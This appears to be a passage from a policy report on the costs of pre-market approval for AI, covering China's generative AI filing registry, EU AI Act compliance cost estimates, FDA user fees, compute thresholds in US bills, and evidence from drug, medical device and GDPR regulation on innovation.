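| Usual time | 2 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |

Sources differ on whether a company that runs an unmodified open-weight model on its own computers needs the full filing. *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, says it does. Qian's *China’s AI Landscape* groups such products with the simpler applications.

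The six-person firm that fine-tunes a model for hospitals would need the full filing if patients could use its service. If only hospital staff used it, the firm would probably be exempt, although lawyers told Bit Wise that officials sometimes include products meant for businesses. The firm could also stop fine-tuning and instead send written instructions to a model that has already been filed, and would then only need to register. As under S. 2938, this easier route would make the firm dependent on a larger developer.

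### How many services, how long and at what price

The CAC's totals have grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the figures for 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
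| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up, so it has since either added capacity or become less thorough. ChinaTalk's count of more than 6,000 filings includes the older and easier algorithm filings.

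Qian puts the usual wait for a new model at two to five months. If officials reject the materials and the company has to start again, the whole process may take up to a year, according to ChinaTalk.

New agencies help companies pass, Woo reported in The Wall Street Journal. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model and received quotes of ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000). This fee covers the paperwork, but the start-up still has to fix the model and pay its staff while it waits. A five-person company faces the same requirements as Alibaba. Large companies complain too. When Zhipu AI sought a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $6 billion, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

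Some companies may make money by filing. Qian found that dozens of cities pay one-time rewards of ¥500,000 to ¥5 million per filing, at least six times the highest quote. The rewards often come with conditions, such as a minimum model size or a local office, so a small firm can't count on one.

Large companies do not dominate the registry's entries. In April 2025, the 20 well-known technology companies listed in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* held 341 of 3,739 entries, or 9%. Organizations with ties to the state held about 22%, which may overlap with the 9%, and foreign companies held 0.5%. Most of the entries were algorithm filings, which are a formality, so the figures show that small firms can complete those filings but are weaker evidence about the tougher review. The shares also do not reflect usage, since an obscure app and a chatbot with 100 million users each count as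 one entry.

### Phones, AI companions and a proposed license

The regime has spread to new products. The filings of September and October 2026 included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. According to Chambers, companion services with a million registered users now need a security assessment, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it. The founder of one companion service, Alien Chat, is being prosecuted over pornographic content that its AI generated.

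Models on phones pose a problem for the CAC because they can work offline. The China Media Project pointed out that the weekly keyword updates reach a model only if it is connected to the internet. The national standard therefore requires providers to activate the model through official channels and send it updates whenever the device goes online. This can work for models that a phone maker installs, but not for open weights that someone downloads onto a private computer.

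In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, with a new section on AI, and took comments until August 2. Under the draft, nobody could run an internet information service without approval from the telecommunications authority, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). This approval would license the operator, so it would be in addition to the review of the model.

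### What the Chinese experience can show

More than a thousand services have passed the review, and Chinese companies have built strong open-weight models while it was in force. This is good evidence against the claim that any approval requirement would halt AI development. It doesn't show that the requirement does little to slow development, because nobody knows how many services China would have had without it.

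The registry also omits failed filings, because the CAC publishes only those it accepts. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Even if none of the 60 models from academic institutions had completed it, about 108 other models hadn't either. Some of these were probably waiting or exempt, and the developers of others may have given up.

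At the same time, Chinese cities were subsidizing computing power and rewarding filings, which encouraged companies to file products they might not otherwise have launched. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes 2022 to early 2025 as a period when Beijing loosened its control over technology companies to help the economy. The filing rule was introduced in the middle of that period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the looser control. Chinese developers also face little foreign competition at home, and some never bore the rule's full burden because it was enforced selectively.

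Products for business customers are mostly exempt from filing, so a heavy burden should have pushed companies toward them. The start-up 01.AI moved from consumers to businesses in early 2025, but mainly by helping them use DeepSeek's models. Competition from DeepSeek is therefore at least as good an explanation. Most leading developers still serve both markets, according to Qian.

The most important difference from the American proposals is that one Chinese filing can cover several versions of a model. Qian found that companies rarely refile when they update a model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Under the national standard, a company need only repeat its own assessment after an important update. A Chinese developer therefore waits once and can then release new versions for years, whereas the Romney group's 2024 framework would have required a license for each model. If a laboratory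 finished a new model every three months and each review took four months, every model would reach the public after its successor was ready.

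## What approval would cost a small developer

Chinese agencies charge $2,000 to $11,000 to prepare a filing, but that is only part of what approval costs a start-up. The best-known European forecasts of the AI Act's costs range from about €6,000 for one product to €400,000 for one company, largely because they measure different things.

### What a developer pays for

Most of the European figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. The study estimated the costs of the draft AI Act by listing the tasks that each requirement would create, estimating the hours they would take and multiplying those hours by a wage of €32. For quality management, it relied on figures from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, for a company with 100 employees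 bringing one medical device to the EU market. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop found his figures the most realistic.

| What the company pays for | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Legal classification and advice | No total; experts charge €250 to €1,600 an hour |
| Setting up a quality management system | €80,100 to €160,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
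| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100 to €97,650 |
| Documentation for one product | €10,000 to €30,000 |
| Outside review of that documentation | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Testing | About €10,000 on average, with a range of €100 to €1 million |
| Registration | €200 |
| Upkeep, including one full-time employee | €71,400 a year |
| Repeat review after updates | No estimate |
| Delay | No estimate |

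A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 before its first sale, plus annual upkeep. A company that only has to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. Neither total includes legal fees or further testing.

Some of these estimates are probably too low. Most experts at the workshop said that €32 an hour was not enough to pay AI specialists, and they expected testing to cost more than €10,000 because the industry had no common test procedures. Companies also said they would need outside lawyers for every part of the work. A hundred hours at €500 an hour would add €50,000. The €30,000 for security would cover some sensible procedures at an ordinary company, but a frontier developer protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service would have to spend far more.

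For smaller companies, Renda and colleagues split each cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees:

cost = fixed part + variable part × (employees / 100)

One estimate puts the first-year cost for a 50-person company without a quality management system at €216,000 to €319,000. These totals add up only if the full-time employee's salary is a fixed cost, although the accompanying table lists it as variable. By the same method, a 12-person company selling face recognition to stadiums would pay about €179,000 to €256,000 if it needed a notified body. That is €15,000 to €21,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at a company of 100.

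The 12-person company with the hiring tool can assess itself, so it doesn't pay for audits or outside review. Its first year would still cost €132,000 to €188,000 on the same assumptions. Dropping the outside assessor saves only about a quarter, because most of the cost comes from running the company as the rules require. The Act does not explicitly require the full security system included in these figures, though Renda and colleagues expected it to become best practice.

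They also estimated that a cheaper procedure, in which an outside body examines one product without auditing the company's management, would cost €16,800 to €23,000. But assessors of medical devices said they seldom examine software this way, because nobody can test it exhaustively and an assessor who missed a defect might be held responsible. Under the final Act, notified bodies also examine the quality management system.

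### Why the 2021 forecasts were so far apart

The European Commission used the research by Renda and colleagues in its impact assessment but reached much lower figures. It started with an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Work on data, documentation and information for users would add about €10,000, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting the cost of work companies would do anyway. The Commission left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make its product work in any case, and €7,764 for human oversight, because the customer pays for that.

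In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the pro-industry Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), used the same research to argue that the Act would be ruinous. He put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which had led the original research, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the figure was grossly exaggerated.

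The two sides disagree about the yearly total because they differ on three assumptions, and changing these one at a time turns one side's figure into the other's.

| Assumption | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compliance adds 17% to all European AI investment, about €65 billion | €11 billion |
| Only 10% of AI systems are high-risk | €1.1 billion |
| Companies would do about 36% of the work anyway | €0.7 billion |
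| Accuracy and human oversight don't count | €0.1 billion to €0.5 billion |

The first row is close to Mueller's figure, and the third is close to the €726 million that Renda and colleagues published. The last row is the European Commission's range, based on the assumption that 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk. Renda and colleagues calculated that outside assessment would add another €727 million if every high-risk system needed it, but the final law lets most providers assess their own systems.

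The share of high-risk systems makes by far the biggest difference. Mueller told Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy belonged to the sectors the Act lists, and called the 10% figure arbitrary. That figure was a guess, but as CEPS pointed out, the Act regulates particular uses within a sector, not whole sectors. A system that drafts discharge letters for hospitals is used in health care but isn't high-risk. Mueller's total for the economy is therefore much too high, even if the true share is 20% or 30%.

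Mueller's figure for a single small company, up to €400,000, is easier to defend. That would take about 40% of the profits of a business with €10 million in turnover. CEPS suspected that the figure was the highest set-up cost (€330,050) plus a year's upkeep (€71,400), which together come to €401,450. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that such a cost would be a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already had quality management systems. Commission staff quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) said it would be "misleading" to include the cost.

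That answer works for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality management system under other laws, but not for a start-up writing its first hiring tool. Renda and colleagues themselves expected small companies to be less likely to have such a system, and the Act requires one from every provider of a high-risk system, including those that assess their own compliance. Haataja and Bryson noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had left out some of the cost categories in its own supporting research.

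Mueller replied to the Commission that if only established companies have these systems, the requirement protects them from newcomers. For a new company with a dozen employees, the €132,000 to €188,000 calculated above is a better guess than either the Commission's €6,000 or Mueller's €400,000.

All of these forecasts depend heavily on method. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) calculated the cost for one small company in several ways and got results from €229,444 to €3.98 million. The headline figures were also still being cited after the draft law they described had been superseded. In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) repeated the €31 billion figure in its headline and argued for lighter rules on behalf of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association.

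### What companies said in 2025 and 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so the newer figures are still mostly expectations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the Digital Omnibus proposal, includes a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Only 44 answered, of which about half had more than 750 employees and a quarter had fewer than 10.

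The Commission asked how much more compliance would cost if harmonised standards were not ready. A fifth of the respondents expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission reported an average of 34%, which is the result if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them gives about 57%. The percentages fit a group of 15 or 30 respondents, so neither average is very reliable.

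The Commission then applied its 34% to its totals from 2021 and concluded that postponing the rules would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year. The new estimate therefore relies on all the assumptions behind the old one and also omits the cost of quality management.

The Commission expected the AI part of the Omnibus to save €297 million to €433 million a year. Its larger figure of €5 billion by 2029 covers all the digital laws in the package. At least half of the AI savings would come from dropping a duty to train staff in the use of AI, which is unrelated to checks before sale and was assumed to cost each company €1,000. The simpler paperwork would save small mid-caps about €2,000 per high-risk system, or €2.5 million in total.

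A separate consultation of small companies, with 106 replies, suggests that money is not their main worry. Asked about difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied to them, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and 12% named a lack of resources. The estimates may therefore need to include the cost of legal classification, which was counted as zero in 2021. Technical standards will help, but *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to put a single one into practice, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35.

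### What an agency might charge

American frontier bills would require different work, such as giving the National Security Agency a copy of the weights, so the European figures carry over only loosely. The likely size of a user fee is easier to guess, because the FDA charges medical device makers for reviewing their products. These are the fees from October 1, 2026, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

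| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Small-business fee as a share of $5 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), for a device similar to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 | 0.1% |
| De Novo, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | $191,020 | $47,755 | 1.0% |
| Premarket approval, for a high-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183 | 3.2% |

A medical device company qualifies for the FDA's small-business fee discount if it and its affiliates have gross receipts under $100 million. Below $30 million, it may pay nothing for its first premarket application, according to Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 MDUFA Fees* (2025). These limits are generous enough that 51% of 510(k) applicants and 81% of De Novo applicants qualified as small, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

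To get the discount, a company has to prove every fiscal year that it is small, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). If it submits an application before the FDA has confirmed its small-business status, it pays the full fee and gets no refund, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fees*. Most device makers also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment. The FDA can waive this fee for small firms in financial hardship, but not for their initial registration.

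The FDA also charges for significant changes to an approved device. The standard fee for the filing, called a "180-day supplement", is $95,510, up 10% in a year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. If an AI agency copied the FDA's system, a developer that updated its model every three months would pay this fee several times a year.

### A start-up and a large firm face the same rule

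Suppose two American companies each need approval for a new model. The start-up expects $5 million in yearly revenue and the large firm expects $5 billion. Each pays $500,000 in the first year. About $190,000 of this is an agency fee at the FDA's standard De Novo rate. The other $310,000 pays for quality management, security, audits and documents. That amount is within the first-year range that Renda and colleagues gave for a company of 100 people, if one euro equals one dollar. Both companies then wait 45 days, as they would under Warner's AI Safety Board bill.

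The cost as a share of yearly revenue is

F / R + s × d / 365

where F is the fixed cost, R is yearly revenue, d is the number of days lost and s is the share of revenue that depends on the new model.

The fixed cost is 10% of the start-up's revenue and 0.01% of the large firm's. Sales lost during the wait, however, grow with the size of the business. If the start-up has nothing else to sell, s is 1 and it loses 45/365 of its revenue, or about $616,000. If the large firm earns a fifth of its revenue from the new model because customers keep paying for its older products, it loses about $123 million, or 2.5% of its revenue.

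The fixed cost and the wait together cost the start-up 22.3% of a year's revenue. The large firm loses over a hundred times as many dollars, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the wait, but the fixed cost is very small for a firm its size. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Start-up | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| Both already have a quality management system, which saves about $115,000 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
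| The start-up gets the FDA's 75% fee discount | 19.5% | 2.5% |
| Three updates in the year, each with a $95,510 fee but no further wait | 28.1% | 2.5% |
| The wait is 21 days, as in S. 5061 | 15.8% | 1.2% |
| The review has no deadline and takes 180 days | 59.3% | 9.9% |
| The start-up has an older model to sell, so only a fifth of its revenue depends on the new one | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The cost of approval depends much more on the length of the wait and whether the start-up already has something to sell than on the fee. A new company with one product is in the worst position. It may have no sales to lose yet, but it still has to pay its staff. If it spends $4 million a year, a 45-day wait uses up about $490,000 of its investors' money.

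The example overstates the loss in some ways. Customers may buy 45 days later, and a company saves on computing while it isn't serving them. A developer can also run its own final tests during the wait. If it had planned 30 days of testing anyway, the rule delays it by only 15 days, and the start-up's total falls to 14.1%. This works much better under a fixed waiting period than when the agency has no deadline, because a fixed period lets the company plan its launch, book advertising and promise customers a date.

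However, the formula leaves out the risk that a competitor reaches the market first. A start-up whose model leads the field for only three months would lose half of that lead to a 45-day wait.

### The price of a 10^26 training run

Very few companies with $5 million in revenue could afford to train a model that crosses the usual American threshold. Epoch AI converts training compute into dollars like this:

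cost = operations / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI uses a peak chip speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. If utilisation is 40% and a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. The cost falls to $56 million at $1 an hour and 50% utilisation, and rises to $281 million at $3 an hour and 30%. These figures exclude salaries, data, failed runs and smaller experiments.

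Some of the proposals would nevertheless cover much cheaper projects. The table uses the $2 and 40% assumptions.

| Proposal | What would bring a developer under the rules | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, S. 2938, FRONTIER Act | Training a model with 10^26 operations | $140 million |
| Sanders bill | Training a model with 10^25 operations | $14 million |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill | Training a model with 10^24 operations | $1.4 million |
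| S. 5061 | Training the small biology model described earlier, if it is good at designing viruses | $25,000 |
| S. 2938 | Fine-tuning an open model for hospitals, if this "substantially modifies" it | $1,700 |

A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore protects small companies well from rules on training, but a bill can still cover them through its definition of a developer. The six-person hospital firm could face S. 2938's duties after spending less on computing than the price of a good laptop. The biology model's developer may also be tiny, but the model poses a real danger, and exempting it because of the developer's size would defeat the rule's purpose.

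A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to cross as chips improve. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $35 million in four years and under $9 million in eight. A well-funded start-up could then be a covered developer even if it were far behind the frontier. The halving time is an assumption, but the price will almost certainly fall.

Meanwhile the leading companies are spending far more. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, used Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion. At that rate, Anthropic spends $140 million in less than a day and a half. A compute threshold that stays at 10^26 will cover smaller and smaller developers unless someone raises it,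 and under S. 2938 only Congress could.

### Relief for small developers

**Thresholds** are the simplest form of relief. A company below the threshold pays only the cost of finding out that it is below it. But in the example above, a start-up that grew past the threshold would suddenly owe $500,000 and have to wait 45 days. The Omnibus proposal of November 2025 proposed extending some relief to small mid-caps with up to €150 million in turnover, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, supported the extension because companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business face the same problems with compliance and capital as before. But the extension only raises the size at which a company faces the sudden increase. Several tiers with gradually heavier duties, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make the increase more gradual.

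A sensible law could use revenue to set fees and paperwork, and compute or capability to decide which models need testing. Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can pay a fee or employ a compliance officer, but not to whether its model is dangerous.

**Fee waivers** would help the start-up less than a faster review. The FDA's discount would save it about $143,000, or 2.9% of its revenue, and a full waiver would save 3.8%. Shortening its wait from 45 to 21 days would save 6.6%, so an agency would help small companies more by reviewing their applications first. The FDA sets its fees to reach a revenue target, so a discount for small companies presumably raises fees for everybody else.

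Quality management is the largest single cost in Europe, so simplifying it could save a small developer more than a fee discount would. If the new simplified option halved the set-up cost for the 12-person company, the company would save €22,000 to €45,000. By comparison, the Commission expected shorter documents to save a mid-cap €2,000. The Commission estimated that the option would be open to about 7,000 more companies, but it did not estimate how much they would save.

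In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under the supervision of the authorities, who advise it on what the law requires. A start-up can find out early whether its product is high-risk, which helps with the problem that small companies complained about most. But sandboxes need a lot of staff. The European Commission planned three full-time posts for its own EU-level sandbox. If each participant took three months of one official's time, the sandbox could handle 12 companies a year. Shared testing facilities can serve more firms, and Renda et al. and Intellera both expected them to lower costs.

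Small developers could save the most money by relying on the approval of the model they build on. If a large developer spends $500,000 on approval and 1,000 companies build on the approved model, the cost works out to $500 per company. A start-up that then had to spend only $50,000 on its own paperwork, with no waiting period, would pay 1% of its revenue instead of 22.3%. China already has a version of this, with a shorter registration for apps that use a filed model.

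The saving depends on not modifying the model. Renda and colleagues considered a company that buys an AI system and retrains it on its own data, and concluded that an assessor would probably want to audit both companies' training data. The small company may be unable to supply the original developer's data. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed people affected by the Act for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* and found that companies building on open-source models had trouble getting the information they needed to comply. The Act exempts most open-source developers from its general duty to inform companies that build on their models. Even where a developer has to help, a start-up has little leverage over a large laboratory, especially one on another continent.

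If the upstream developer replaces its model in March and withdraws the old version in June, every company that relied on the old approval has three months to check its product again. A law could require developers to keep approved versions available for, say, two years. The large developer would then have to reserve some computing capacity for old versions, and customers using them would be left with known flaws unless the developer could fix security problems without a new review.

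## How regulation affected innovation in drugs, medical devices and apps

A developer facing a costly approval rule can pay, drop the product or never start it. Cost forecasts cannot show which response is most common, so both sides of the AI debate look to industries where governments have already tightened or relaxed the rules. The best-studied cases are drugs and medical devices, which often need a regulator's approval, and mobile apps, which don't need approval but have had to comply with a strict EU data protection law since 2018.

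### New drugs after 1962

A 1938 law required American companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a fixed period, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked. It gave the FDA control over tests on people and removed the deadline for objecting, so companies had to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

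The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active substance between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the new law, he fitted this equation to data from 1948 to 1962:

n = a + b × X + c × P − k × N

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P measure recent drug sales and spending on doctors, and N is the number of new drugs that companies have already introduced. In this model, companies want to sell more drugs as the market grows, and each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they already have.

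The equation predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He also concluded that patients lost far more by going without good new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

With this method, anything else that reduced the number of new drugs after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest research opportunities, thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better science may have led companies to run more safety tests voluntarily. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the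 law passed. In Peltzman's equation, nearly all of that fall is due to changes in demand, but he fitted the equation to only 15 yearly figures.

The evidence doesn't support the FDA's initial response that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of drug sales, compared with 5.5% for those introduced between 1967 and 1971.

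Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the law's effect from other causes. Britain had the same science and its own thalidomide victims, but did not require proof that drugs work until 1971. By Peltzman's figures, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That ratio fell by 54%, compared with the 66% fall that his equation implies for the later period, so the comparison supports about four-fifths of his estimate. The true effect may be larger because, as Grabowski and colleagues point out, Britain introduced its own safety review in 1963 and British companies developed many drugs with the American market in mind.

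The size of the effect is much less certain. Another economist, Martin Baily, had estimated that the law raised the research spending behind each new drug by a factor of 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues re-estimated his equation with five more years of data, the factor rose to almost ten.

Peltzman's paper also leaves out drug safety, including the benefit of preventing another thalidomide. Preventing disasters is the main benefit that supporters of AI licensing expect. If people spent $100 billion a year on frontier AI, a loss equal to a 10% tax would cost them $10 billion a year. A law that removed a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster would prevent an expected loss of the same amount. Drug studies can help estimate the cost of such a law but are of very little use for estimating its benefit.

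Later evidence suggests that much of the cost came from waiting. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The FDA kept its power to refuse drugs, but the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to figures cited in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz 2007). The economists Tomas Philipson and Eric Sun estimated that the faster reviews brought society $18 billion to $31 billion, and that any loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Subtracting the highest safety cost from the lowest benefit still leaves a gain of $1.4 billion.

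### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most makers of low-risk Class I devices only have to register. Makers of Class II devices have to show that their device is similar to one already on sale, and makers of high-risk Class III devices have to run clinical trials and get premarket approval.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the FDA took 34% longer to review the first company's device of a new high-risk kind than to review later companies' devices of that kind. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

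The first device of its kind took longer to approve mainly because neither the FDA nor the company knew what evidence to expect, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, later applicants got approval about six months, or around 40%, sooner. If an AI agency opened without written tests, every developer would face the same uncertainty.

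Stern also found that small firms were less likely to go first. The share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. These firms may have been unable to afford the longer wait, or they may have lacked money for the research itself. FDA records don't show which, because they leave out the devices that companies abandoned before applying.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved existing types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. Rogers compared devices moved from 1980 to 2015 with several control groups, including similar devices that stayed in their class and others that the FDA moved later. The data came from patents, FDA applications, insurance claims and injury reports.

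| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Typical cost of the old procedure | $75 million | $24 million |
| Patent filings | Up 200% | Up 40% |
| Entry by firms with no earlier approved device | Up tenfold | Up 200% |
| Price of medical procedures that use the device | No measurable change | Down 25% |
| Reports of injuries and deaths | Some rates rose, but not significantly | Down significantly |

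Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation the most. One reason is that companies learn with experience how to deal with the FDA. In an example based on Rogers's estimates, a firm with no earlier approvals waits two years, while a firm with one earlier approval waits one year.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance generally protected the makers of Class II devices from lawsuits. When their devices moved to Class I, they lost that protection and had a new reason to be careful. Safety improved most at large firms, which have the assets to pay damages, as Shavell's theory predicts.

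Rogers also looked at a later group of devices whose makers had no such protection to lose. The devices' safety did not change noticeably when the FDA stopped reviewing them, so the review itself seems to have added little safety for these simple products. This group is the closer match for most of the AI bills, which would add a review and leave liability unchanged.

The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that the FDA moved only established kinds of device, which it had watched for years and judged safe enough, while a new frontier model has no such record. Rogers calculates that moving every Class II device to Class I might bring benefits of up to $132 billion a year, or 77% of current American spending on medical devices. That is hard to believe, because it assumes that the move would affect the remaining devices in the same way as those the FDA picked out as less risky.

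Rogers's results support a rule that lets products leave the approval system once they have a good record. The process would have to be quick to be useful for AI. The FDA spent about ten years on the contact lens decision, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

The EU moved in the opposite direction with its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021 and requires more clinical evidence than the old rules. Under the regulation, most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a Czech study, reports that an assessment under the old rules cost 150,000 to 600,000 koruna (roughly €6,000 to €24,000). It concludes that the new rules may drive some small firms out of medical devices but could stimulate innovation at larger ones. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the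 Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* identifies lack of knowledge as one obstacle for start-ups that make medical software, since they have to pay for expertise they don't have.

These two studies mostly describe burdens and expectations, so they are weaker evidence than Rogers's comparison. The EU provided stronger evidence in 2023, when it gave the makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates. The notified bodies could not have handled all the applications by the original deadline, and hospitals might have lost devices they were already using.

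### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the EU on May 25, 2018. It doesn't require companies to get approval before they sell a product, but it restricts what they can do with personal data and creates fixed compliance costs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by 47%.

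The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have put developers off launching popular apps as well as weak ones. Developers probably couldn't predict which apps would succeed, or they would have dropped only the weakest. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

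Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and had missed a large cleanup by Google. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and then removed apps that developers had not updated. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had been removing outdated apps all along, hardly changed in the first half of that year. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of Google Play revenue, which makes it harder to believe that a European law removed a third of the world's Android apps.

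This criticism is convincing for the apps that disappeared but weaker for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's cleanup can't explain. But Apple's store is not a true control group, because the GDPR applied to both stores, and something else, such as a saturated market, could have reduced entry in both.

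A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence of the law's effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries in which companies that depended heavily on EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline. Fixed compliance costs can evidently favor large firms even under a law that doesn't require approval before sale.

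### Approval as a mark of quality

Approval can also help the companies that have to go through it, because buyers who can't tell a good medicine from a useless one won't pay what the good one is worth. Katz gives the example of a British company that in 1891 promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its Carbolic Smoke Ball. The ball did not prevent influenza, and the carbolic acid in it is a poison.

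Suppose half of all medicines work and are worth $100 to a patient, while the other half are worthless. A patient who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50, so a company whose good medicine costs $60 to make will leave the market. If a regulator keeps the worthless medicines out, patients will pay up to $100, so the company can make a profit even if approval adds $30 to its costs.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) made a related argument with a mathematical model. A regulator sets a higher standard than the firm would, and it can't see the firm's private estimate of its product's quality, so the firm has to run experiments in the open. Suppose the firm's early research amounts to four successes in ten small tests, which gives an expected quality of 4/10, or 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. Without a regulator,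 the firm would start selling immediately. With one, it runs another test, and a success raises the estimate to 5/11, or about 0.45. A weaker product with three successes in ten tests would need two more successes in a row to reach 5/12, or about 0.42.

Buyers then know more about the products on sale. In the model, they buy more and switch more readily to better products, even if approval does little to improve quality.

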